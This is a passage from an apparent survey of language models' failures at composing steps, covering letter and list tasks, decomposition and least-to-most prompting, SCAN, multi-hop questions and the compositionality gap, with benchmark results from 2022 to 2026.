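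So both explanations hold, for different parts of the task. Much of the 2020 reversal failure and the low last-letter scores may come from the model not seeing how words are spelled, so these results are weaker evidence about composition than the two-step word problems. The k-th letter experiment is better evidence, because the model still picked the wrong letter after writing a numbered list of every letter.

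### Letter tasks in 2025 and 2026

Newer models count letters better than they locate them. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven non-reasoning models on words of 4 to 10 letters. The best of them, GPT-4o, correctly counted how often a letter appeared in a word 89% of the time, but it correctly located the letter's first appearance 65% of the time and its last appearance 63% of the time. The seven models averaged 77% for counting, 44% for locating the first appearance and 32% for locating the last.

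Researchers still disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from tokens. Uzan and Pinter found that models located a letter less often when it was in a longer token, but that the number of tokens in a word made almost no difference. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight open models could state how many letters a word has. Without written reasoning, the models were right on 97.7% of English words that formed a single token and 46.2% of those that took six or more. Words with many tokens also tend to be long, so length may explain part of that drop. Random strings were easier than English words with the same number of tokens, which fits the idea that letters are harder to count when more of them share a token.

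Language models have difficulty locating items by position even when the task doesn't involve spelling. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that models have trouble finding the last few items in a list, even though they can count the items. Among the Qwen3.5 models, counting accuracy was 78% at 2 billion parameters and 100% at 9 billion. Picking the item at a given position is the same operation that text-davinci-002 got wrong with its numbered letters.

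Results also depend heavily on the model. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that LLaMA-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models counted letters correctly close to 33% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly gave the same answer, usually 1, whatever the word. In the tests by Larni and colleagues, models with at least 27 billion parameters scored at least 90% in 25 of 32 results on four short tasks, such as recognizing palindromes. But when the eight models had to copy the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, the best score with four demonstrations was 6.75%.

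Demonstrations no longer reliably help. When Qwen3.6-27B wrote out its reasoning before answering, it correctly judged whether a string was a palindrome 95.5% of the time with no demonstrations, 81.9% with one, and 88.6% with four.

The strongest models can count accurately much further. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 counted repeated characters correctly, apart from a few slips, up to about 317. Across 77 models that can switch written reasoning on or off, turning it on produced a median change of zero in how far they could count, although median token use rose 224-fold. Input format mattered more. One leading model could count up to 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§).

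A line or two of code can pick out and join letters, so a model doesn't have to do this itself. Larni and colleagues recommend leaving the hardest of these operations to ordinary software.

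## List reversal and longer inputs: procedures that stop at the lengths shown

GPT-3 models often followed a procedure correctly at the lengths shown in the demonstrations but failed to apply it to longer inputs. Reversing a list of words is a cleaner test of this than letter puzzles, because a model can copy whole words without knowing how to spell them.

### Reversing a list by halves

Khot and colleagues asked davinci-001 to reverse lists of everyday objects. Every prompt contained three demonstrations with lists of three to five items, and the test lists had 4, 6, 8 or 10 items. The chain-of-thought demonstrations label each item ("First is laptop. Second is photo. Third is clip"), repeat the labels and items in reverse order, and then give the answer. This method did not generalize at all to lists longer than those in the demonstrations. A ten-item list needs labels from "sixth" to "tenth",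 which no demonstration contains, so the model had to extend the pattern.

The researchers then used decomposed prompting to make the procedure recursive, meaning that it calls itself on smaller versions of the same problem. It relies on a simple rule:

reverse(list) = reverse(second half) + reverse(first half).

Lists of four or more items go through another split. Shorter lists go to the ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. One of the demonstrations works through four items:

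| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Number and count the items | 1. newspaper, 2. glasses, 3. laptop, 4. bottle |
| Take the first half | newspaper, glasses |
| Take the second half | laptop, bottle |
| Reverse the first half | glasses, newspaper |
| Reverse the second half | bottle, laptop |
| Join them, second half first | bottle, laptop, glasses, newspaper |

Reversing each half takes a new call to the same prompt. A list of ten is split into two lists of five, and each of those is split into lists of two and three. The chain-of-thought prompt therefore never has to reverse more than three items, and accuracy on the longer lists rose greatly.

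The model still has to generalize to longer lists, because the demonstrations split lists of four and five items and it must number and split lists of ten. But splitting is mostly copying, since the items stay in their original order.

As a control, Khot and colleagues wrote the same recursive procedure into a single chain of thought. It failed, and they attribute this to the length and complexity of the text, which is more than 150 words long for a five-item list. The demonstrations in the single chain of thought also never split a half again, which the procedure requires for lists of eight or ten. With separate prompts, the program does this by calling the splitting prompt again.

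The researchers also tried removing one item at a time:

reverse(list) = reverse(everything after the first item) + first item.

Removing single items was more accurate than halving on long lists but took more calls to the model. A ten-item list needs seven splits instead of three. Khot and colleagues say the number of calls grows with the logarithm of the list's length for halving and with the length itself for removing single items. The logarithm fits the depth of recursion, but the total number of calls for halving also grows roughly in proportion to length, because the model has to reverse every piece. Halving takes three splits for ten items and seven for twenty.

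Removing one item may have worked better because the model doesn't have to divide the length by two and find the midpoint. One demonstration in the printed halving prompt also mistakenly gives "glasses" as the end of the second half, when it is the end of the first.

### A stronger model with a longer limit

Text-davinci-002 already solved this reversal task, so not all GPT-3 models failed on short lists. Khot and colleagues chose davinci-001 to show that decomposition could bring a weaker model close to the stronger one.

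Text-davinci-002 also had a length limit, but a higher one. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, gave it four demonstrations with up to five items each and tested it on lists of up to 30. With answer-only prompts, it did not generalize well beyond 20 items. Written steps that labeled the items A, B, C and so on did not help much.

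The same model copied random digits almost perfectly up to 80 digits, so long inputs alone were not the problem. Qian and colleagues point to the distance between an item and its copy. If the answer immediately follows a list of n items, each item in a copied list is n places after its source. In a reversed list, the k-th item is 2k − 1 places after its source, so the distance grows from 1 to 2n − 1 as the model writes. This could also explain why recursion helped davinci-001, since recursion replaces one long reversal with copying and several short reversals.

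Text-davinci-002 also could not reliably copy more than 30 repeats of the same digit. Qian and colleagues suspect that the model finds its place by matching the last few digits it wrote against the input, which works for 8 3 9 4 but not for 2 2 2 2.

### Least-to-most prompting

Least-to-most prompting handles longer inputs by building up from a small case. Zhou and colleagues applied it to the last-letter task, using demonstrations with lists of two and three words. For the list "worm, jackson, widow, car", the method works as follows.

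1. A prompt with a worked example has the model break the list into growing sublists: the first two words, the first three, and the full list.
2. A second prompt shows how to solve "think, machine" from scratch, giving "ke". It then solves "think, machine, learning" by starting from "ke" and adding g.
3. A program sends the sublists to this second prompt in order, along with all the earlier sublists and their answers. The model writes "mn", then "mnw", then "mnwr".

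The first stage worked for every list tested, up to twelve words long. The chain-of-thought prompt in the main comparison used the same two lists as demonstrations, but it built "keg" from its three letters instead of from "ke".

The table gives accuracy for code-davinci-002 on 500 lists of each length. The "per word" columns give the reliability each score would imply if errors were independent.

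| Words | Answer-only | Chain of thought | Per word | Least-to-most | Per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 84.2% | 95.8% | 94.0% | 98.5% |
| 6 | 0% | 69.2% | 94.0% | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| 8 | 0% | 50.2% | 91.7% | 83.0% | 97.7% |
| 10 | 0% | 39.8% | 91.2% | 76.4% | 97.3% |
| 12 | 0% | 31.8% | 90.9% | 74.0% | 97.5% |

In the five answer-only failures that Zhou and colleagues print, the model gave a single letter or repeated one of the input words, so none was close to the correct answer.

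With chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy fell more on longer lists than compounding errors alone would explain. If the model had stayed as reliable per word as it was on four-word lists, it would have solved 60% of the twelve-word lists. It solved 31.8%, because its reliability per word fell from about 96% to 91%. The gap was much smaller with least-to-most prompting, which solved 74.0% of the twelve-word lists, compared with the 83% that constant reliability per word would have given.

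Most errors came from joining the letters. In all five failed chains of thought that Zhou and colleagues print, one for each list length, the model named each word's last letter correctly but joined the letters wrongly. For "pattern, vote, afterwards, solemn", it listed n, e, s and n but wrote "ness", a common English ending, instead of "nesn". With chain of thought, this final step gets longer as the list does, and the model has to write up to twelve letters in the right order at once.

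Least-to-most prompting adds one letter at a time, but the model still has to copy the string it has built so far. In a sample of 20 failures on twelve-word lists, Zhou and colleagues found 19 joining errors: 12 dropped a letter and 7 added one. In one example, the model joined "dte" and "w" and got "dte". Only one of the 20 failures involved a wrong last letter.

On four-word lists, 7 of 20 failures had another cause. The model treated the first two words as an extension of an earlier answer, although no earlier answer existed. Adding two more demonstrations eliminated this error in the sample.

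Extra demonstrations helped chain-of-thought prompting much less. With eight demonstrations and a 573-token prompt, it scored 38.4% on twelve-word lists, while least-to-most prompting scored 74.0% with a 123-token prompt.

Least-to-most prompting still depends on a model that can do the individual steps. With this method, the older code-davinci-001 scored 19.6% on four-word lists and 0.1% on twelve-word lists, even with four demonstrations.

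### Longer commands in SCAN

The gap between the methods was even wider on SCAN, which tests whether a model can translate simple commands into sequences of actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. SCAN's length split reserves the longest action sequences for testing, so a system trained on the remaining examples has to produce longer outputs than it has seen.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 14 demonstrations of translating commands. For least-to-most prompting, they added eight demonstrations of breaking a command into shorter ones. For example, "look around right thrice and walk" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". The model translates these in order, using its earlier answers to translate the later commands.

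| Prompt | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 16.7% | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| Chain of thought | 16.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Least-to-most | 99.7% | 76.0% | 60.7% |

The chain-of-thought prompt contained the same 14 translations, with all their written steps, and did no better than the answer-only prompt. Written steps were therefore not enough for SCAN, and the model also needed a sequence of shorter commands leading up to the full one.

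The model wrote repeated actions in shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2, and a script expanded them. All three methods used this shorthand, so it cannot explain the differences between them. In a separate test, models given a few demonstrations expanded such expressions correctly 99.7% of the time.

Code-davinci-002 failed on only 13 test commands with least-to-most prompting. In seven, it treated "after" as "and", which put the actions in the wrong order. In the other six, it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" to a phrase containing "around". In one of those six, it should have repeated a four-fold action three times, for a total of 12, but wrote 9.

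### How much the prompt-writer does

In all these experiments, people worked out the procedure before the model carried it out. The two least-to-most demonstrations for the last-letter task amount to a small recursive program in plain English, with a starting case and a rule for adding a word. For SCAN, Zhou and colleagues chose demonstrations that covered the meaning of every kind of command. They compare their 14 demonstrations with the more than 15,000 training examples that specialized systems used, but those systems had to learn the meanings from examples, while the people who wrote the prompts already knew them.

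In the "tutor" method of Qian and colleagues, the model writes actions for a cursor instead of writing out the answer directly. The actions move the cursor one place, check for the end of the list, or copy the item. For reversal, the cursor moves left. With 15 demonstrations of up to five items, the method reached 100% accuracy at every length tested. The model has little to learn because it only needs to repeat the same short cycle until the cursor reaches the end of the list.

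Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that decomposition prompts usually don't transfer between domains. A prompt that breaks down math word problems does not teach a model to break down a question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" They say their results on last letters and SCAN were excellent because those tasks are easy to divide.

Math word problems are harder to divide, and the gains there were smaller. With one demonstration of a two-step problem, least-to-most prompting raised code-davinci-002's score on GSM8K from 60.9% to 62.4% overall, and from 39.1% to 45.2% on problems that took at least five steps. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost every problem it had missed if they wrote the decomposition by hand. Finding the right steps was therefore a large part of the difficulty.

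Writing a good procedure can be hard for people too. In early experiments, three of the researchers who introduced chain-of-thought prompting tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two could not write a prompt that worked, but the third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. On the coin-flip puzzle, accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who wrote the chains of thought, compared with 50% for guessing. A failure with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot do the task.

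A procedure can also look right but fail. *Why Prompt Design Matters and Works* (2025) prints two sets of instructions for reversing a list. One has the model take letters from the left of the list and add each to the front of a new string, which works. The other has it move each letter in turn to the right end of the list, which turns "abcd" into "bcda", "cdab", "dabc" and finally "abcd" again.

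The model still had to apply the procedure to new words and to inputs several times longer than those in the demonstrations. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompts also spelled out a complete procedure, and the model often failed to apply it to longer inputs. The experiments are good evidence of how reliably models could carry out a procedure in different formats, but little evidence of whether they could have found one themselves.

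### Longer inputs in 2025 and 2026

Models can now learn some decompositions themselves. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, inside a harness, which is software that controls what a model reads and what it can do. Their harness keeps a long input outside the model's prompt. The model writes code to inspect the input and can send pieces to fresh model calls. They rewarded the model for good results on short tasks, then tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. Its scores on the long tasks came close to those on the short ones, while the same model trained without a harness improved less.

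The strategies also transferred between some domains. Training the model to find texts with a similar writing style helped it find similar math problems, because both tasks involve comparing and ranking many documents. This goes beyond what Zhou and colleagues achieved with fixed prompts, but the transfer was limited to domains that share a structure, and people still designed the harness.

Separate prompts may also help because they hide misleading text from the model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained small models from scratch to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One version read the entire worked solution so far, as in chain of thought. The other read only the current subproblem and the answers to any smaller problems within it. Both were nearly perfect on solutions of up to 595 tokens, the longest in training.

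| Length relative to the training limit | Whole solution visible | Only current subproblem visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts, which are rules simpler than the intended one that still fit all the training examples. Suppose a model must accept strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If the training strings have at most four symbols, the only correct ones are 01 and 0011. A model that memorizes those two strings makes no errors in training but rejects every longer correct string.

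A model given the whole solution has more opportunities to learn shortcuts. To test this, the researchers built training examples in which a number elsewhere in the solution always matched the final answer, then removed that match in the test. The model given the whole solution answered with that number 92.7% of the time and was right 7.0% of the time. The model given only the current subproblem was right 87.3% of the time.

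They also proved that this kind of shortcut causes errors when a model's rule for the whole solution is simpler than any rule that fits the subproblems alone. The model must then answer at least one training subproblem correctly within the full solution but wrongly when it is given alone. These were small models that learned one task from scratch, so they are only indirect evidence about why GPT-3 did better with separate prompts.

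More training does not always help a model handle longer inputs. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), a model trained with reinforcement learning on sequences of five and six characters still scored 0% on seven-character sequences if it had never seen that length before.

Leading models handle much longer inputs than GPT-3 did, but they still have limits. In the counting tests of *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, each model's accuracy collapsed within a narrow range of lengths around its limit, whereas code-davinci-002's accuracy on last-letter concatenation declined gradually as inputs grew longer.

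Exact copying also remains difficult. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made from two symbols, ranging from 128 to about 4,000 symbols long. All three failed on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy often fell well below 50% on the longer ones. The models did worse on strings with more exact repetition, as text-davinci-002 had with repeated digits in 2022.

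Wen and colleagues gave much the same explanation that Qian and colleagues suggested four years earlier, that models find their place by matching nearby symbols instead of tracking position. They traced the problem to how models represent position. In standard models, the distance from a symbol to its copy changes with the length of the string. Wen and colleagues instead gave each token a row and a column, so that a symbol and its copy on the next line are always the same number of columns apart. One-layer models trained on copying with this scheme copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times their training length.

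## Multi-hop questions: knowing each fact but not combining them

A language model can know that Hamlet's country is Denmark and that Denmark's capital is Copenhagen, yet answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Unlike letter and list tasks, which put all the material in the prompt, a factual multi-hop question leaves out the bridge entity, the middle answer that links one fact to the next, so the model has to find it and then use it. Researchers can also ask about each fact separately, so they can check directly whether a model fails to combine facts it knows.

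### Counting the gap

Press, Zhang and colleagues named this failure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). They asked the GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick, in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), summarize the result: the models consistently failed on full questions even when they got the separate hops right. The compositionality gap measures how often this happens:

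gap = (both hops right, full question wrong) ÷ (both hops right).

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) wrote 20 two-hop chains, such as Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, and tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on them. The model answered every first-hop and second-hop question correctly but only 12 of the 20 full questions, a gap of 8 out of 20, or 40%. Its typical error was to give the bridge entity as the answer.

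Totals are not always enough to calculate the gap, so an experimenter has to match the results question by question. Llama-3.2-1B got 19 first hops, all 20 second hops and 12 full questions right, so it answered both hops correctly in 19 chains. If the chain whose first hop it missed was among its 12 correct full answers, the gap is 8 out of 19, or 42%. Otherwise it is 7 out of 19, or 37%.

The gap is a stricter test than the p² rule for word problems because it excludes questions on which the model got any single hop wrong. A model that could reliably combine the facts it answers correctly on their own would have a gap close to zero.

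Twenty questions give only a rough estimate, since 8 failures in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 64%. When Yavuz reworded the full questions, Qwen3-1.7B got 14 of the 20 right, and its gap fell from 40% to 30%.

### The gap in larger models

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether newer models still had the gap. They built 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)), such as finding the birth year of a song's artist or translating the opposite of a word into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples that paired an input with its final answer and showed no intermediate steps. Llama 3 3B, an open model from Meta, had a gap of between 20% and 100%, depending on the task. Across tasks, how often it got every hop right did not correlate with how often it got the final answer right.

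They then tested a wider set of models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples each.

| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 72% |
| Llama 3 405B | 39% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 74% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with written reasoning | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, with written reasoning | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the gap shrank less as models grew. Llama 3 did not improve at all between the 70-billion-parameter model and the instruction-trained 405-billion-parameter model. Written reasoning helped more than size in the OpenAI pair, where the gap fell from 49% to 18%. The cause of that drop is uncertain because OpenAI does not publish how the two models differ.

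The table is weaker evidence about factual questions than it appears. Only two of its four tasks chain facts about the world. One goes from a park to its country to that country's capital, and the other goes from a book to its author to the author's birth year. The remaining two are the Spanish opposites and an arithmetic task, which adds 100 to a number and doubles the result. The prompts also gave bare pairs instead of full questions, so a model had to infer the rule from the demonstrations, and some failures may come from not inferring it. The percentages are also not directly comparable with those for GPT-3.

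The earlier work on GPT-3 found no such improvement with size, according to *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026). That paper reports the same pattern in GPT-2 models trained on artificial facts. Models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters correctly answered 93 to 94% of single-hop questions but 1% of two-hop questions. The paper attributes this gap to what the models were exposed to in training rather than to their capacity.

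### What to divide by

Papers use the same words for different fractions when they report how often a model fails to combine facts it knows. Suppose a model answers 100 two-hop questions and knows both hops of 50. It gets 30 of those 50 right, and it guesses 5 of the other 50 correctly. The 20 failures to combine known facts are 40% of the questions whose hops it knew, 20% of all the questions, and 31% of the 65 it got wrong.

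Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, measure failures to combine facts as a share of wrong answers. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, two documents that together contained the answer, sometimes in different languages. In up to 18% of its wrong answers, the model had answered both sub-questions correctly. The figure was 14% when the question and both documents were in English. These percentages mostly reflect how many wrong answers had other causes, so they don't show that the model combines facts better than one with a 40% gap.

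The measured gap can also be too large because the model didn't reliably know the facts. It may give the right date once and the wrong one when the question is reworded slightly. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted a fact as known only if a model answered it consistently across several wordings. It also required the correct answer to each sub-question. Its questions concern dates and the order of events, such as whether the telephone or flight came first.

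This stricter rule removed 15 to 44% of the cases the usual method would have counted, but it lowered the overall failure rates by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so unstable knowledge explains some of the gap but not most of it.

Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were nearly equal on single facts, with 88 to 90% of their answers stable, but differed widely on questions that combined two facts.

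| Model | Usable questions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 25 | 12% |
| DeepHermes-3 | 19 | 47% |

Yu and colleagues link the differences to how developers trained the models after pretraining. Qwen3-8B learned from rewards for correct answers, while DeepHermes-3 learned to imitate written reasoning. However, the 47% is only 9 questions, and the models differ in other ways. Comparing two dates is also easier to plan than a chain, because both events appear in the question and neither lookup depends on the other. Failure rates fell by a factor of three to five with written reasoning.

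### Demonstrations that did not teach the hops

In 2022, GPT-3 often failed to learn single hops from a few multi-hop demonstrations that contained them. The evidence comes from CommaQA, a dataset Khot and colleagues used. Its names are invented, so the model can't answer from memory and has to find each fact in a passage full of similar ones.

One question asks which awards went to movies whose producers were born in 1910. The solution runs as follows.

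| Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who was born in 1910? | Teeplemole, Muntaril |
| Which movies did they produce? | Feetsaw, Zalate, Premercy |
| Which awards did those movies win? | Zorgion, Chowwurst, Hallowcock |

The question has three hops but takes six lookups: one for the year, one for each of the two people and one for each of the three movies. If errors are independent, a model that gets each lookup right 95% of the time gets the whole list right about 74% of the time. At 90% per lookup, that falls to about 53%. A modest error rate on single facts can therefore make the final answer wrong, even if the model chooses every step correctly.

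The chain-of-thought prompts listed the facts leading to each answer. For decomposed prompting, the researchers moved the reading of the passage into separate prompts, each with eight question-and-answer examples. The prompt that planned the sub-questions didn't contain the passage. Decomposed prompting was more accurate than chain of thought in every comparison. Giving each type of question its own reading prompt helped slightly more than using one for all types.

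Accuracy on questions that combined familiar relations in new ways fell with chain of thought and rose slightly with decomposed prompting. Khot and colleagues attribute the rise to the particular relations in that test, which their reading prompts handled more easily, so it does not show that new combinations were easier.

These results are more about the difficulty of individual hops than about the compositionality gap, since there was no evidence that the model could answer the single-hop questions reliably. They still show why demonstrations of a whole question can be a poor way to teach its parts. Each demonstration includes a whole passage, so few fit in the prompt. As in the letter experiments, the separate prompts had more variety and less clutter.

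### Searching for one fact at a time

Khot and colleagues also tried 300 held-out real questions from each of the datasets MuSiQue, 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA. They compared three ways for code-davinci-002 to answer: from memory, from paragraphs that a search engine found using the full question, or one sub-question at a time with a new search for each.

For example, searching for where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was made can find the page about the ride, but nothing in the question points to the page about its maker. With decomposition, the model first finds the maker's name, then uses it in the next search. Finally, it answers the original question from a prompt containing the paragraphs from both searches.

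Searching once and searching for one sub-question at a time both beat memory alone on all three datasets. Searching by sub-question beat a single search on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA but only matched it on HotpotQA, perhaps because one search already found enough for many HotpotQA questions. On HotpotQA, decomposition mostly helped smaller models.

The gains on the other two datasets come partly from better search as well as better reasoning. Naming the bridge entity makes the search more accurate, so the model has better paragraphs to read. The method also needed a large model to write the sub-questions, because smaller models could not reliably produce them in the right format. Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, could reach scores comparable to those of systems using only code-davinci-002 when a GPT-3-sized model wrote its sub-questions.

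Sub-questions can help even when the model already has the right documents. Meng and colleagues took the questions that Gemma 3 27B got wrong despite answering both parts correctly, and guided it through the sub-questions before asking for the final answer. Its score for word overlap with the correct answers rose from 7.2% to 39.8%. Telling the model to think step by step fixed only some of the failures. The dataset supplied the sub-questions, so the model did not have to work out what to ask.

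### Why written steps did not help on StrategyQA

In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting still failed on some factual questions. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pear would sink in water, that require facts the question doesn't mention. In their demonstration for the pear question, Wei and colleagues state that a pear's density is about 0.6 grams per cubic centimeter, less than that of water, and conclude that the pear would float.

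Text-davinci-002 scored 65.9% with answer-only prompts and 65.4% with chain of thought. Results were better for other models and for a second task, judging whether sentences about sports are plausible.

| Model | StrategyQA, answer-only | StrategyQA, chain of thought | Sports, answer-only | Sports, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 65.9% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 82.4% |
| code-davinci-002 | 67.1% | 73.2% | 71.7% | 98.5% |
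| PaLM 540B | 68.6% | 77.8% | 80.5% | 95.4% |

Guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so these scores overstate how many questions the models can answer without guessing. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its score s is k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2s − 1. By this estimate, text-davinci-002 could answer about 32% of the StrategyQA questions without written steps and 31% with them. For PaLM 540B, the share rose from 37% without written steps to 56% with them.

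Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain why text-davinci-002 failed to improve. Its base model, code-davinci-002, gained six points on the same questions, and the two had presumably learned much the same facts. The sports scores also show that text-davinci-002 could benefit from writing facts down. Most of the sports questions follow the same plan. For example, to judge whether the soccer player João Moutinho could catch a pass in an American football game, a model has to identify his sport and the sport of the event. Almost every StrategyQA question needs a new plan, so a demonstration about pears offers little help with a question about laptops. That may be why the gains were smaller on StrategyQA, though it does not explain why text-davinci-002 gained nothing.

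Wei and colleagues also warn that models often reach the right answer to such questions through wrong reasoning. A yes-or-no score cannot distinguish a model that combined two facts from one that guessed correctly.

### Answers that skip the middle fact

Models can also guess correctly when a question has an open answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is supposed to work out that she was born in 1984, then recall that the United States hosted the Olympics that year. But it may get the right answer without the year, because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appeared in the same training text or because it learned that "United States" often follows "the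 country of".

Such shortcuts make the compositionality gap look too small, because they let a model answer correctly without combining the facts. Yang and colleagues found that 85% of the questions in one earlier dataset were open to shortcuts. They also criticized the questions that Press and colleagues had used for GPT-3, which were meant to be combinations the models had never read, because nobody had searched training text to check.

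Their own test set, SOCRATES, removes shortcuts in several stages.

1. They chose pairs of facts whose ends have no obvious link. This excluded the Johansson question, because she was also born in the United States.
2. They dropped questions whose middle answer is easy to guess from a name, such as the country of the University of Washington.
3. They searched 4.8 billion documents from public training collections and removed every question whose starting point and answer appeared in the same document.
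4. When testing a model, they left out questions that it could answer without seeing the starting point.

The document search and other dataset filters cut about 100,000 candidate questions to 7,232. The search can't rule out every shortcut, since companies rarely release their training text. As a further check, the researchers looked for the pairs with Google Search, and the results for some types of question remained strong.

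Across 41 models, success depended mainly on the type of intermediate answer. On questions whose individual facts they knew, the best models answered more than 80% correctly when the intermediate answer was a country, but about 6% when it was a year. When the models wrote out their steps, accuracy was much higher and varied less across types.

An overall average would hide this difference because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions go through a year and only 166 go through a country, so the average is close to the score for years. The figure of 80% also comes from relatively few questions. Still, the two numbers are a good reason not to describe a model with a single compositionality gap.

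The datasets from the GPT-3 era have a similar weakness. Meng and colleagues started with 3,417 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, then discarded any that their models could answer with at least one necessary document missing, which left 1,312. Models in 2022 knew less and would probably have needed the documents more often, but their scores on these datasets are still unlikely to measure only how well they combined facts. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that performance falls by a factor of nearly three when researchers remove direct shortcuts.

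However, a model that gets the intermediate question wrong has not necessarily taken a shortcut. With documents in mixed languages, Gemma failed the sub-question about the bridge entity in up to 33% of the cases where it answered the full question correctly. Removing words from the document about that entity still made the correct final answer less likely, so the model was using the document. It seems to have used the connection without being able to state it when asked.

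### Multi-hop questions without written steps in 2026

Without writing anything down, models in 2026 can combine more facts than GPT-3-era models could. A test from January 2026 linked facts through numbers to make shortcuts unlikely. One question was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

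| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. If each hop after the first succeeded 60% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro would solve 22% of them. The same rate predicts 36% on three-hop questions, which is close to its actual score. The scores for Gemini and Claude come from prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 added after the question. Without these numbers, Gemini scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions.

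Missing facts do not explain the low scores of recent models. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, it scored below Claude Opus 4's 31% on two-hop questions, so its compositionality gap was above two-thirds. Missing facts may account for some of the errors of older models such as GPT-4.

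The Gemini result is less certain than the others. Google offers no way to turn off that model's reasoning, so the researcher who ran the test wrote the start of the model's reply and rejected any response that included reasoning. The researcher estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores. The questions also came from a limited set of templates, and scores depended on which facts were used. With more familiar facts, Claude Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

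Putting the facts in the prompt makes the task easy for a strong model but not for a small one. When the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the question, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every two- and three-hop question and more than 75% of those with four hops. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave newly trained models of up to 8 billion parameters a much simpler problem. Three sentences give people's birth years, three more each say that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and the question asks for a birth year. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. The best models reached about 50%, and most of their gain over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

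Those models had no training beyond text prediction, so their results are little evidence of what later training could add. But the results show that a two-hop question can be hard even when the model doesn't have to remember anything. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained from scratch on artificial facts failed two-hop questions when the second fact had appeared only on its own in training.

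Ward, Gould and Woodruff used a broader measure in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, code and other subjects. For each model, they estimated the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 reached about three minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The doubling time could be anywhere from 167 to 691 days, and for some benchmarks the human times came from another model. Some of the questions test memory more than reasoning.

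Early estimates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were around 30 minutes, far above that trend. One possible explanation was that the test questions had been in the model's training data. In September 2026, a researcher checked this with 24 new prompts, running each at least 20 times. GPT-6 Astra matched or beat an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every prompt.

Four of the prompts end with the same three hops. The model has to find the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The prompt that starts from Belgrade takes only these three hops, and each later row of the table adds one.

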